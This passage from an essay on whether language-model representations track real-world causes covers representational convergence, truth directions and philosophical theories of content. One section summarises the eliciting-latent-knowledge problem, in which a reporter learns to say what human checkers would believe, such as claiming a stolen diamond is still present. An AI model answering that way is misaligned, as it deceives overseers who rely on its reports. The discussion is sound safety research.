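The logarithm is almost the same quantity as M for the towns on the coast road. So according to this proof, the two networks share only a table of which events tend to happen close together. The table is symmetric, so it doesn't record which of two events came first or which caused the other. All three worlds that could have produced the simplified weather log would give the same table. Huh and colleagues also allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. Even perfect convergence therefore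 wouldn't mean that the networks had recovered the physical causes of the data.

The assumption that observations preserve events, which some of the identifiability theorems also need, is the one that text most clearly violates. A photograph of the sky over the weather station distinguishes a hailstorm from a thunderstorm, but the keeper writes STORM for both. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and ask how an image could express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that when one kind of data leaves things out, networks trained on different kinds can agree only about the information that both kinds share. Their test with captions of different lengths gave this some support, since more detailed captions led to closer agreement between language and vision models. Another limitation is that their proof covers contrastive learners, while most language models learn by predicting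 the next token.

### How closely do image and text models agree?

Huh and colleagues measured the agreement between language models and vision models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model represented as most similar to that image, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that caption. The score is the share of these neighbors that match, meaning the image and caption come from the same pair. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the two models typically shared one or two neighbors out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong or weak agreement.

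Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of agreement between models rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider activations can increase similarity by chance, and deeper models have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair of layers looks better by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the comparison many times. They set a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

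After this correction, measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities lost most of their trend. One such measure's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbor measure's correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that image and text models increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds the link between performance and similarity only in the nearest-neighbor measure. A match limited to near neighbors is much weaker than the structural match the hypothesis suggests.

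Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models from older and newer families after another group had reported that the trend no longer held for recent models. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, often noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement wasn't significantly correlated with mathematical ability, which suggests that it reflects knowledge of the kinds of things that appear in pictures.

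With good captions, image and text models shared more than 30% of their neighbors, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues found less agreement between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. So the agreement between separate image and text models is real, and larger than the original 0.16 suggested.

Model size may not be the cause. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. The small model was trained with an objective related to LeJEPA's, without predicting tokens. But its training text accompanied 940 million web images and probably describes visible things more often than ordinary text does, so its higher score may come partly from the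 data.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that scale won't close the remaining gap, because pictures and words contain different information. In one example, two photographs of small birds on branches have almost identical captions (a similarity of 0.97, where the maximum is 1), but a vision model gave the photographs a similarity of −0.06. They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%.

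They infer that no linear map can translate between the two kinds of representation. That conclusion is too strong, because their theorem requires analogies to hold exactly and real ones hold only approximately. There were also only 746 concepts, fewer than the number of dimensions in many models, so some linear map could fit every concept and still fail on new ones. The analogies came from a dataset designed for words, which puts vision models at a disadvantage, since a photograph of Paris may not show which country the city is in. But the basic point about information still holds, and Huh and colleagues accept it.

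### A shared world or shared habits?

Even if image and text models came to agree much more closely, it wouldn't be clear what they had converged on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the events in Huh and colleagues' argument are not representations, so representations could not converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the hypothesis has no criterion for what determines a representation's content, so it could count a spurious correlation as a genuine representation.

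A simpler explanation for the agreement is that people made both kinds of data. People choose what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to put online, and they write about many of the same things for many of the same reasons. For example, polar bears and penguins live at opposite ends of the earth, but they appear together in cartoons, on Christmas cards and in books about cold places. An image model and a text model might therefore both represent them as close together. Their agreement would be good evidence of what people draw and write, but not of where the animals live.

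Even if shared human habits explain the match, the world may still play a part, because it shapes many of those habits. People photograph and write about birds on branches because birds sit there. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a vision model on footage that nobody framed or selected, such as video from cameras fixed to wild animals or left running in forests. If that model matched text models as closely as models trained on web photographs do, photographic habits could not explain the match. If the match mostly disappeared, even for things that appear in both the footage and the web photographs, those habits would be the more likely source.

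## When people wrote the text, which cause could a latent match?

Writers can describe only what they have noticed, read about or made up, whereas a camera can record a bird that the photographer never noticed. So the world usually affects text by first affecting what somebody believes. These beliefs are also physical causes of the text, since changing them would change what the person writes. A latent for some fact might therefore match the fact itself, one writer's belief about it, or what people generally say about it.

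### A river with two lengths

Write W for a fact about the world, B for a writer's belief about it and T for the text. If the world affects the text only through the belief, then

P(T | B, W) = P(T | B).

A predictor that already had the writer's belief would not predict the text any better if it also had the fact. Most prose has a writer, but there are exceptions, such as the readings a river gauge prints.

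Suppose a river is 90 km long, but a popular atlas mistakenly lists another river's length, 110 km. Of the people who write down the length, 95% copy the atlas and 5% have measured the river themselves. The best forecast is then 95% for "110" and 5% for "90", with an average penalty of 0.20 if each figure is one token. A model that reversed these probabilities, favoring the true length, would have an average penalty of 2.85, so training pushes the model towards the atlas's mistake.

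The true length still matters slightly, because it determines what the 5% write. But it isn't a cause of what the other 95% write, because they would copy 110 from the atlas even if the river were 80 km long.

Now suppose that people who travel the whole river by boat also publish their average speeds and journey times:

| Average speed | Time if the river is 90 km long | Time if it is 110 km long |
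|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 18 hours | 22 hours |
| 9 km/h | 10 hours | 12 hours 13 minutes |
| 15 km/h | 6 hours | 7 hours 20 minutes |

A model that used 110 km to predict these times would be wrong about every boat. It could store a separate time for each speed, but a single latent for the true length takes up less room and also works for speeds that never appeared in training. The travellers needn't know the length, only how long their own trips took. The equation above still holds, with B now standing for a traveller's belief about the trip. The true length is useful because the model can't observe those beliefs and the length helps determine all of them. So a latent could match a physical cause that none of the travellers ever knew. (Whether it would be *about* the river, and not the travellers' logs, depends on one's theory of content.)

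The same model could still complete "The river's length in kilometers is" with 110. Next-token training doesn't penalize a model for using one length to predict journeys and another to predict the figure people quote, and here both predictions would be correct.

The journey times help only if they are independent of the atlas. If the travellers had calculated them from the atlas's figure, every text would agree on 110 km and nothing would reveal the mistake. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting, the training objective did nothing to filter out false data that was internally consistent.

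### Identifying an unnamed city

Language models can combine scattered traces of this kind, at least when researchers prepare the data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances and directions between well-known cities and cities identified only by labels like "City 50337". The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just pick a nearby city.

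When asked to name the hidden city, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five cities. They also gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The questions contained no distances, so the models must have stored something about each place during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and didn't let it write out its reasoning.

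In another task, each training document contained a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues used the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to each bias to identify which coin a model had trained on, and were right in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. A model can therefore extract a quantity that doesn't appear in any single document.

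In these experiments, though, a program calculated the distances from real coordinates, so the statements depended on W without passing through anyone's beliefs. GPT-3.5 had also already learned much geography from ordinary text, so it only had to work out which familiar city fitted the distances. The label "City 50337" helped too, by marking which statements were about the same city. In a task where the data came from a mixture of two functions and had no such label, GPT-3.5 usually failed to identify the two functions, though it beat the baseline. Evidence in ordinary text about a river's true length would be more like this harder task.

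### Modeling the writer

The forecast of 95% for 110 is best only if the model can't identify the kind of writer. If the writer has already thanked a survey crew, 90 is much more likely. A model that could always identify the kind of writer from the earlier text would reduce its penalty from 0.20 to almost zero.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models infer the beliefs and desires of the writer. In his account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes. The desires matter because writers may not state what they believe. A boat-hire firm might know that a river is 90 km long and still advertise it as 110 km. The model receives only the text, but the writer's beliefs and desires help predict what comes next.

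Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its writer believes. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote them. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of writer with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average activations for the first kind of writer, 89% of what it generated matched those writers' beliefs.

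This latent matches a real cause of the articles, but that cause is a set of beliefs. The truth of the statements doesn't affect the articles, so separating true statements from false ones wouldn't help the network predict the articles.

Evidence from larger models is less clear-cut. TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. According to Andreas, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included facts relevant to the questions, so the model had learned more correct answers than its usual output suggested, and the prompt affected which answers it gave. But a model imitating a careful professor is still imitating a person's beliefs. If professors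 look up the river in the atlas, the model should also answer 110 as Professor Smith.

Language models also track the situation a text describes, which needn't be anyone's belief or a fact about the world. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas probed models as they processed instructions for pouring colored liquids between beakers. Andreas said in his 2024 talk *Language Models as World Models* that the probe identified each beaker's state with about 75% accuracy, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing ever changes. Editing a beaker's encoded state also changed the instructions the model generated. For instance, after the researchers changed a beaker's encoded state to empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it. Andreas thought these latents probably hold mostly what the text has said about an object, and what that implies.

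### Pooling what many writers know

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model learns a "collective world model". Each person builds an internal model of their surroundings by perceiving and acting. People then adjust their language to each other until it reflects what they have jointly experienced. A language model reverses this encoding of experience in language, and its latents come to have the same structure as people's internal models.

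The travel logs show what pooling can achieve, since together they contain a length that none of the travellers measured. But Taniguchi and colleagues also treat each sentence as a sample from an inference that takes everyone's experience into account, and much text isn't produced that way. If 95 of 100 statements of the river's length are copied from the atlas and the other five come from independent surveys, the average of all 100 is 109 km. Someone combining the evidence properly would count the atlas once and average the six independent sources, which gives about 93 km. Next-token training counts every copy, and a model can learn to discount the copies only if doing so improves some other prediction, such as a journey time.

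They also claim that the model's latents must mirror the structure of people's internal models, because language is the only link between the two. That doesn't follow, because different sets of beliefs can produce the same text, just as three different worlds could produce the simplified weather log. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have little direct empirical evidence for their hypothesis.

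In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) leave out the writer and treat each token as a partial observation of the state of the world, drawn from P(x | s), where x is the token and s is the state. In their account, "He dropped the glass, and it shattered" records a change from an intact glass in someone's hand to a broken one on the floor. A model could in principle infer from many such sentences the states and the rules that connect them. Alaswad and colleagues concede that this inference faces the identifiability problem, which more text alone may not solve.

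The river example shows why leaving out the writer matters. When 95 people copy one atlas, they all repeat its error, and another thousand copies would only make the error look more certain. If text were simply a noisy observation of the world, the errors might average out over enough documents.

They also list things that text tends to omit: exact quantities, events that happen at the same time, and what people privately perceive. They expect models trained on text to be weak on these and stronger on causes, intentions and the order of events. This seems plausible, although in the experiments with unnamed cities, a model could recover a location fairly precisely when people wrote the numbers down. Their own experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it uses a small game whose players always see the full state.

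### Truth or common opinion?

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones along a single direction in a language model's activations. This would be surprising if models had latents only for what writers believe. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) recounts how Collin Burns and colleagues found such a direction without labels, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that these "truth directions" carry over from one subject to another.

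Neither result separates truth from common opinion. People who think the river is 110 km long also reject the claim that it isn't, so common opinion passes the same consistency test. For most statements a researcher would think of, such as "Paris is in France", the truth also matches what people generally say.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how a truth direction could arise from prediction alone. In its simplified setting, each training sequence contains two statements, and either both are correct or both have random wrong answers, so a correct first statement guarantees a correct second one. A one-layer network learned, in effect, to compare the first answer with the one it had stored and to predict the second answer more confidently if they matched. In real text, the equivalent would be learning how reliable the writer is.

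But the stored answer is whatever the training text usually gives. For the river, that answer is 110, so a document that repeated the atlas's mistake would count as reliable and an accurate survey would not. A direction that arose in this way would track how well a document agrees with the training text.

Later work on trained language models suggests that the signal is real but limited:

- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that whether they do is closely related to how capable they are.
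- *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that one direction captures less of what a full linear probe can read when the model can't produce many of the facts itself. The signal therefore depends on what the model has learned, as well as on what is true.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that early layers mostly encode a direction that sorts affirmative statements correctly but gets negated ones backwards. In one early layer it explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that handles both. The second direction took over by the middle layers.

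The early direction would class "Paris is not in France" as true, as we might expect if it tracked whether "Paris" and "France" belong together. A model could learn that by counting how often words appear together. The later direction takes account of "not", so it is a better candidate for tracking truth, but it could still be tracking what most people would agree with.

One experiment suggests that a model's answers can follow repeated text even when that text is labeled false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that presented false claims as facts. In some versions, every document began with a notice that its content was false. The notice made the models less likely to adopt the most outrageous claims but had no effect on more plausible ones. A writer who labels a claim false presumably doesn't believe it, so a model that tracked the writer's beliefs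 should have learned to reject the claim.

To find out what a truth direction tracks, a researcher needs false statements that most of the training text asserts but other evidence in the text contradicts. The river example would be suitable. If a probe trained on uncontroversial facts classified "the river is 90 km long" as true, that would be evidence that the direction tracks more than opinion. If it classified "the river is 110 km long" as true instead, the direction might track opinion, or the model might never have combined the journey times into a length. The researcher would have to check separately that the model predicts the journey times for boats it hasn't encountered.

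### Two ways to answer a question

AI safety researchers have studied the same ambiguity in a setting where it could be dangerous. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI includes a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The predictor can forecast this footage reliably only if its latents somehow reflect the tampering, even though a person watching the video would notice nothing.

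The developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's latents and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's latents for where the diamond is and puts them into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

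If the people labelling the training cases make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and have the same training loss. They disagree only when people would be fooled, as in the hidden theft, where the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the labels contain mistakes, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces them.

The atlas presents the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read river lengths from a language model's activations, using the atlas for labels. The atlas is right about almost every river, so the probe could be reading either the length that governs journey times or the figure that people quote. The two differ only for the misprinted river, where the probe would give 90 if it read the actual length and 110 if it read the quoted figure. The human simulator may also be easier to learn from a language model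 than from the vault's predictor, because the language model was already trained to predict what people write.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose the checker, a person or program that judges the answers, makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any system over others that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the checker instead of answering honestly. If the checker makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the checker.

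The first result shows that the simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Real training favors some solutions over others and might favor the translator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables. This makes an honest answer easier to define than it would be for a model whose latents match nothing people have a word for.

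One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's latents change, since the human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the latents as random numbers to choose among answers that a person would find plausible given the video. Its answers would vary with the latents without reporting what they encode.

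For the river, a more specific test could rule out that trick. The researcher could find the latent that determines journey times and change it from the value for a 90 km river to the value for a 45 km one. The forecast for a boat at 5 km/h should then fall from 18 hours to 9. The probe's answer should fall from 90 to 45 if it was reading that latent, but stay at 110 if it was reading the figure that people quote. The researcher must first identify the latent for the true length without relying on the atlas. That is feasible for a river, because boat logs provide an independent record, but much harder for something like a hidden theft, where people may have no such record.

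## What would make a latent be about its cause?

Suppose researchers found the latent that governs a model's forecasts of journey times, and it matched the river's true length. It would match the travellers' logs equally well, because the model learned the length from them, so something other than the match must make the latent about the river rather than the logs. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about, and they have several theories of what determines it. They developed most of these theories for people, animals and older kinds of computer program, so applying them to a network that receives only text takes some work.

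### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a computer program could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He compares the program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might succeed, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language would go from one definition to the next without ever learning what any character means, which Harnad calls a "merry-go-round".

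Harnad proposes tying the basic symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina and learn which features distinguish those shapes from the shapes of other animals. "Horse" would then name the resulting category, and the system could combine symbols to form new ones, such as "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes".

But this ties the symbol to images on the retina, and it's still unclear what makes those images about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make this objection and extend it to proposals that link words to other words, database entries or another speaker's understanding. In each case, one representation leads only to another. They think language models face the same problem. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because training shapes them around patterns in text, but they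 might still only be linked to other numbers.

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's problem ill-posed because it assumes a system that starts with ready-made symbols, and mentions that Luc Steels declared the problem solved in the title of a paper. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) argues, in effect, that none of the proposed solutions explains aboutness. These verdicts may not conflict. A robot with a camera can learn to tell horses from donkeys, which solves one problem but leaves open what its internal states are about.

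*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on expressions, such as a language model, can't learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. In the paper's story, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies from patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow similar messages. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

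As a prediction about language models, this has held up poorly. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often give sensible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the islanders might never discover the octopus's deception. Its messages may still mean nothing, but that can no longer be because it fails at conversation.

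Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One reply is that the relations among words mirror the relations among things, so a clever enough octopus could work out which word goes with which thing by matching the two patterns. According to Williams, the philosopher Anders Søgaard has defended a reply of this kind.

### Why a matching pattern is not enough

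Suppose four towns stand at the corners of a square, and a network encodes each town as a point, with the right distances between the points. Of the 24 ways to pair the points with the towns, eight preserve every distance. The first point can go with any of the four towns, the point opposite it must go with the opposite town, and the other two points can go with the remaining two towns in either order. The distances alone therefore don't determine which point stands for which town.

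A less regular layout removes this ambiguity. If all six distances between the towns are different, only one pairing of points with towns preserves them. But the points would still match a scale model of the region on someone's table as well as they match the region itself.

The mathematician Max Newman found a more serious difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning we know that some relation holds among physical things in a certain pattern, but not which relation it is. Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that Newman thought this tells us almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of things can be organized into the pattern.

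The claim that some relation arranges four things in a square is true of any four things. For example, we can assign the moon, a teapot, a left shoe and the Eiffel Tower to the corners of a square and call two of them "linked" if their corners are next to each other. If that relation seems too artificial, we can name the things at two opposite corners with Latin letters and the other two with Greek letters. Two things are then linked exactly when their names come from different alphabets. Newman did something similar with one Latin letter and three Greek ones.

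Russell couldn't reply that only the important relations count, because on his theory we know nothing about these relations that would let us compare their importance. But Gurnee and Tegmark's result isn't trivial, because they chose latitude and longitude in advance and their probes could have failed to find them. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* similarly argues that if we know the structure of particular relations, we know a great deal, though not the identity of the objects, as with the towns on the square. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) also defends Russell, arguing that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative. But even an informative match doesn't make a latent about latitude, since the researchers supplied that label.

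Hilary Putnam argued around 1980 that even knowing which sentences are true wouldn't settle what their words refer to. If "Moscow" referred to the moon and "the moon" referred to Moscow, we could reinterpret every other expression to compensate. "Is north of" would apply to the moon wherever it now applies to Moscow, and vice versa. "Moscow is north of Rome" would still be true, and so would every other sentence that was true before. This can be done for any reshuffling of objects, so the text of a complete and accurate library would not rule out the strange interpretation for a model trained on it.

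It seems natural to object that "Moscow" can't refer to the moon because the moon didn't cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that we can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Michael Devitt and David Lewis answered that causation itself is supposed to connect "Moscow" to the city, whatever the word "cause" refers to. That seems right, and it means we should base a theory of content on a real relation between a state and a thing, not on a more detailed description.

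The usual remedy is to count only the structural matches that the system exploits. Williams takes this condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who illustrates it with the color of neurons. Differences in hue among someone's neurons might happen to mirror a pattern in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue, so the hue doesn't represent the pattern.

### Reliable information

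The theories are easier to compare when applied to a single latent. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes can read a city's coordinates from Llama-2. Suppose the code for these coordinates puts Moscow 500 km too far west because news stories so often mention Moscow alongside Western capitals. The code is mistaken if it's about the city, but it may be exactly right if it's about how people use the word "Moscow". The text is the near cause of the code and the city is a more distant one, and a theory of content has to determine which of these causes the code is about.

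Fred Dretske built a theory of content on information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. In his strict version, from 1981, a state carries the information that something is the case only if

P(it is the case | the state) = 1, given what the receiver already knows.

By this standard, a latent that copies the weather station's needle carries the information that the needle reads LOW, but not the information that the pressure is low, because the pressure is low on only 75% of the days when the needle reads LOW.

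The strict standard also leaves no room for error, since a state can't carry the information that the pressure is low unless the pressure is low. If we relax the standard to 70%, the latent can be about low pressure, and it seems to be wrong when the needle sticks at LOW on a fine day. But the same latent is a perfectly reliable sign that the pressure is low or the needle has stuck. If that is its content, the latent is right on the fine day too, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the content that allows for mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

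Dretske suggested that the information a state carries during learning fixes its content, and that errors can occur afterwards. It's hard to say when a person stops learning a word, but a network's training ends on a known date. This doesn't help with Moscow, though, because throughout training the code was 500 km out and was a better guide to which words appear near "Moscow" than to where the city is.

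This preference for the near cause is general, because information about places reaches the model only through text. By the data-processing inequality, its latents therefore carry at least as much information about the text as about the places. Dretske thought a state could be about a distant thing if several different routes lead from that thing to the state. For example, the names "Moscow" and "Moskva" and the phrase "the capital of Russia" might all produce the same code, and they have the city in common. But they also appear near similar words, which is probably why a network would give them similar codes.

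On the informational theory, the code is about patterns in text and isn't mistaken. Williams notes a further difficulty for anyone who disagrees. Smoke usually appears where there is fire, but people write about cities they aren't in and cities that have been destroyed or never existed.

### The history of a word

In another tradition, what a representation is about depends on its history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has just met Peano's name in a one-sentence article, texts the same words to a friend. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano describes Gödel instead, so that belief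 can't be what connects him to Peano. He is connected through a chain of people using the name, which leads back to Peano himself.

The same idea explains how people can talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech. They use the word for whatever experts call an elm. If that is enough to refer to something, Bender and Koller's octopus could use "coconut" to refer to coconuts even though it couldn't recognize one.

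On this theory, the same word can refer to different things in two identical networks. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have written the same sentences about "water" while referring to different liquids. Models trained on the two planets' writing would have the same parameters, but the word "water" in their outputs would have different causal histories. The text is only one step in each history, so according to the theory the word refers to the more distant cause, the liquid.

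Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They argue that it depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and they consider what membership might require:

- Speakers may have to draw suitable inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Connections between words are what language models learn best, so this shouldn't be an obstacle.
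- Speakers may have to intend to use a word as others do. Children manage this without ever thinking about reference, but it isn't clear whether a language model has intentions of even this simple kind.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. Most people would accept that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we naturally assume he means it. The example shows that someone can refer to things without ever seeing them, but leaves open whether a system can do so without intending anything.

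*Asymmetric Communication* would set a stricter requirement. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who held that a claim's content depends on what the speaker is committed to by making it, what entitles them to make it and what follows from it. On this view, internal representations get their content from the practice of giving and assessing reasons, so a world model alone is "a representation without a practice". Satisfying any of the other theories discussed here would then not be enough to give a latent content. The view would also seem to deny content to the cells in a rat's brain that track its location, which is hard to accept because what those cells represent helps explain how the rat finds its way.

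A bigger problem is that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about the words a model produces, not its latents. A photocopier also prints words that refer to Moscow, and nobody thinks its internal states are about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that language models mostly write new sentences, so no human author can supply the meaning. They also argue that information from other people can connect internal states to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

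If latents can inherit reference from words in this way, the code for Moscow is about the city and is wrong about its location by 500 km, just as Luke is wrong about Peano. But the history of the name explains only which city the code is about. Something else has to make a direction in Llama-2's activations stand for longitude, because people have no history of using that direction as they do the word "Moscow". The theory also explains little about causes that nobody names. The keeper of the weather station never writes the word "pressure", so no word in the log has a history that leads back to the pressure itself.

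### What training selected for

Ruth Millikan and others explain error in terms of a state's function, an approach called teleosemantics. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because the fact that earlier hearts pumped blood explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying information about something, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that the state carry the information and that the system use the state because it carries that information.

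A representation's function can also determine whether it is about a near or a distant cause. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past. Its ancestors survived because many of those things were nutritious, so on Shea's account the snapping is for catching food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. The dark shape is a nearer cause of the snapping than the food is, but it doesn't explain why the habit lasted.

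In a language model, training takes the place of natural selection. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people hear about it for a while. A model that still names Warsaw is wrong if its task is to identify capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people write. He concludes that the task of a model that has only been pretrained is prediction, because false but probable text would have counted as a success throughout pretraining.

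Developers usually train models further on people's preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which judges choose the more factually accurate of two answers, and training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. They argue that this gives some internal states the function of tracking facts, since training retains those states because they help the model give true answers. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can have this function without always fulfilling it.

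In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod argues that it would be odd if such a marginal stage determined whether language models have content, since it isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could do impressive things without any such states. The reply seems fair, since the amount of training doesn't determine what the training selects for.

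It's more worrying that judges can reward only what they believe is accurate. For example, judges who trust the mistaken atlas will reward the answer 110 km. In every case, the judges' opinion explains the rewards, and the facts help explain them only when they have shaped that opinion. By the standard on which the frog's snapping is about food, the function of the model's states would then be to track what judges think, as with the human simulator in the vault. Training that scored answers against a measuring instrument would avoid this problem.

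Coelho Mollo and Millière also defend a more controversial claim, that next-token training alone can sometimes select for states about the world. Their argument resembles Sutskever's point about compression. A model can save space by tracking a situation instead of storing the many ways to describe it. But in the simplified weather log, the most compact description left out a real cause. They also cite the Othello network, but a program generated most of its training games, so those games didn't come from a physical board.

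Their last argument concerns tasks that a model picks up from its prompt. In an experiment they cite, Patel and Pavlick gave models a few color names paired with numerical color values and asked for the values of other colors. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may acquire the task of matching the real colors while it processes such a prompt, and that this task would select activations that suit it. This kind of selection is harder to accept as a source of function. A heart has its function because pumping blood led to more hearts, whereas the activations disappear when the model has finished with the prompt, and their success doesn't cause anything about them to persist.

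If functions come from history, a network's parameters alone don't determine what its latents are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained one. The two networks would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states would have no content, because nothing selected them. Many people will find this hard to believe. It would also mean that researchers have to study training records as well as activations to find out what a latent is about.

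Whether the code is mistaken about Moscow therefore depends on how the model was trained. If the model was trained only to predict the next token, the code probably isn't mistaken, because placing Moscow too far west fit the news stories and improved the predictions. Suppose the developers then trained the model on questions such as how far Moscow is from Warsaw, and judges graded the answers using an accurate map. The true distance is about 1,150 km, and a model that relied on the code might answer 650 km. Training would discourage that answer, so any error that remained in the code would be a mistake about the city. If none of the questions depended on where cities are, the extra training would give the code no new function.

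### The match that does the work

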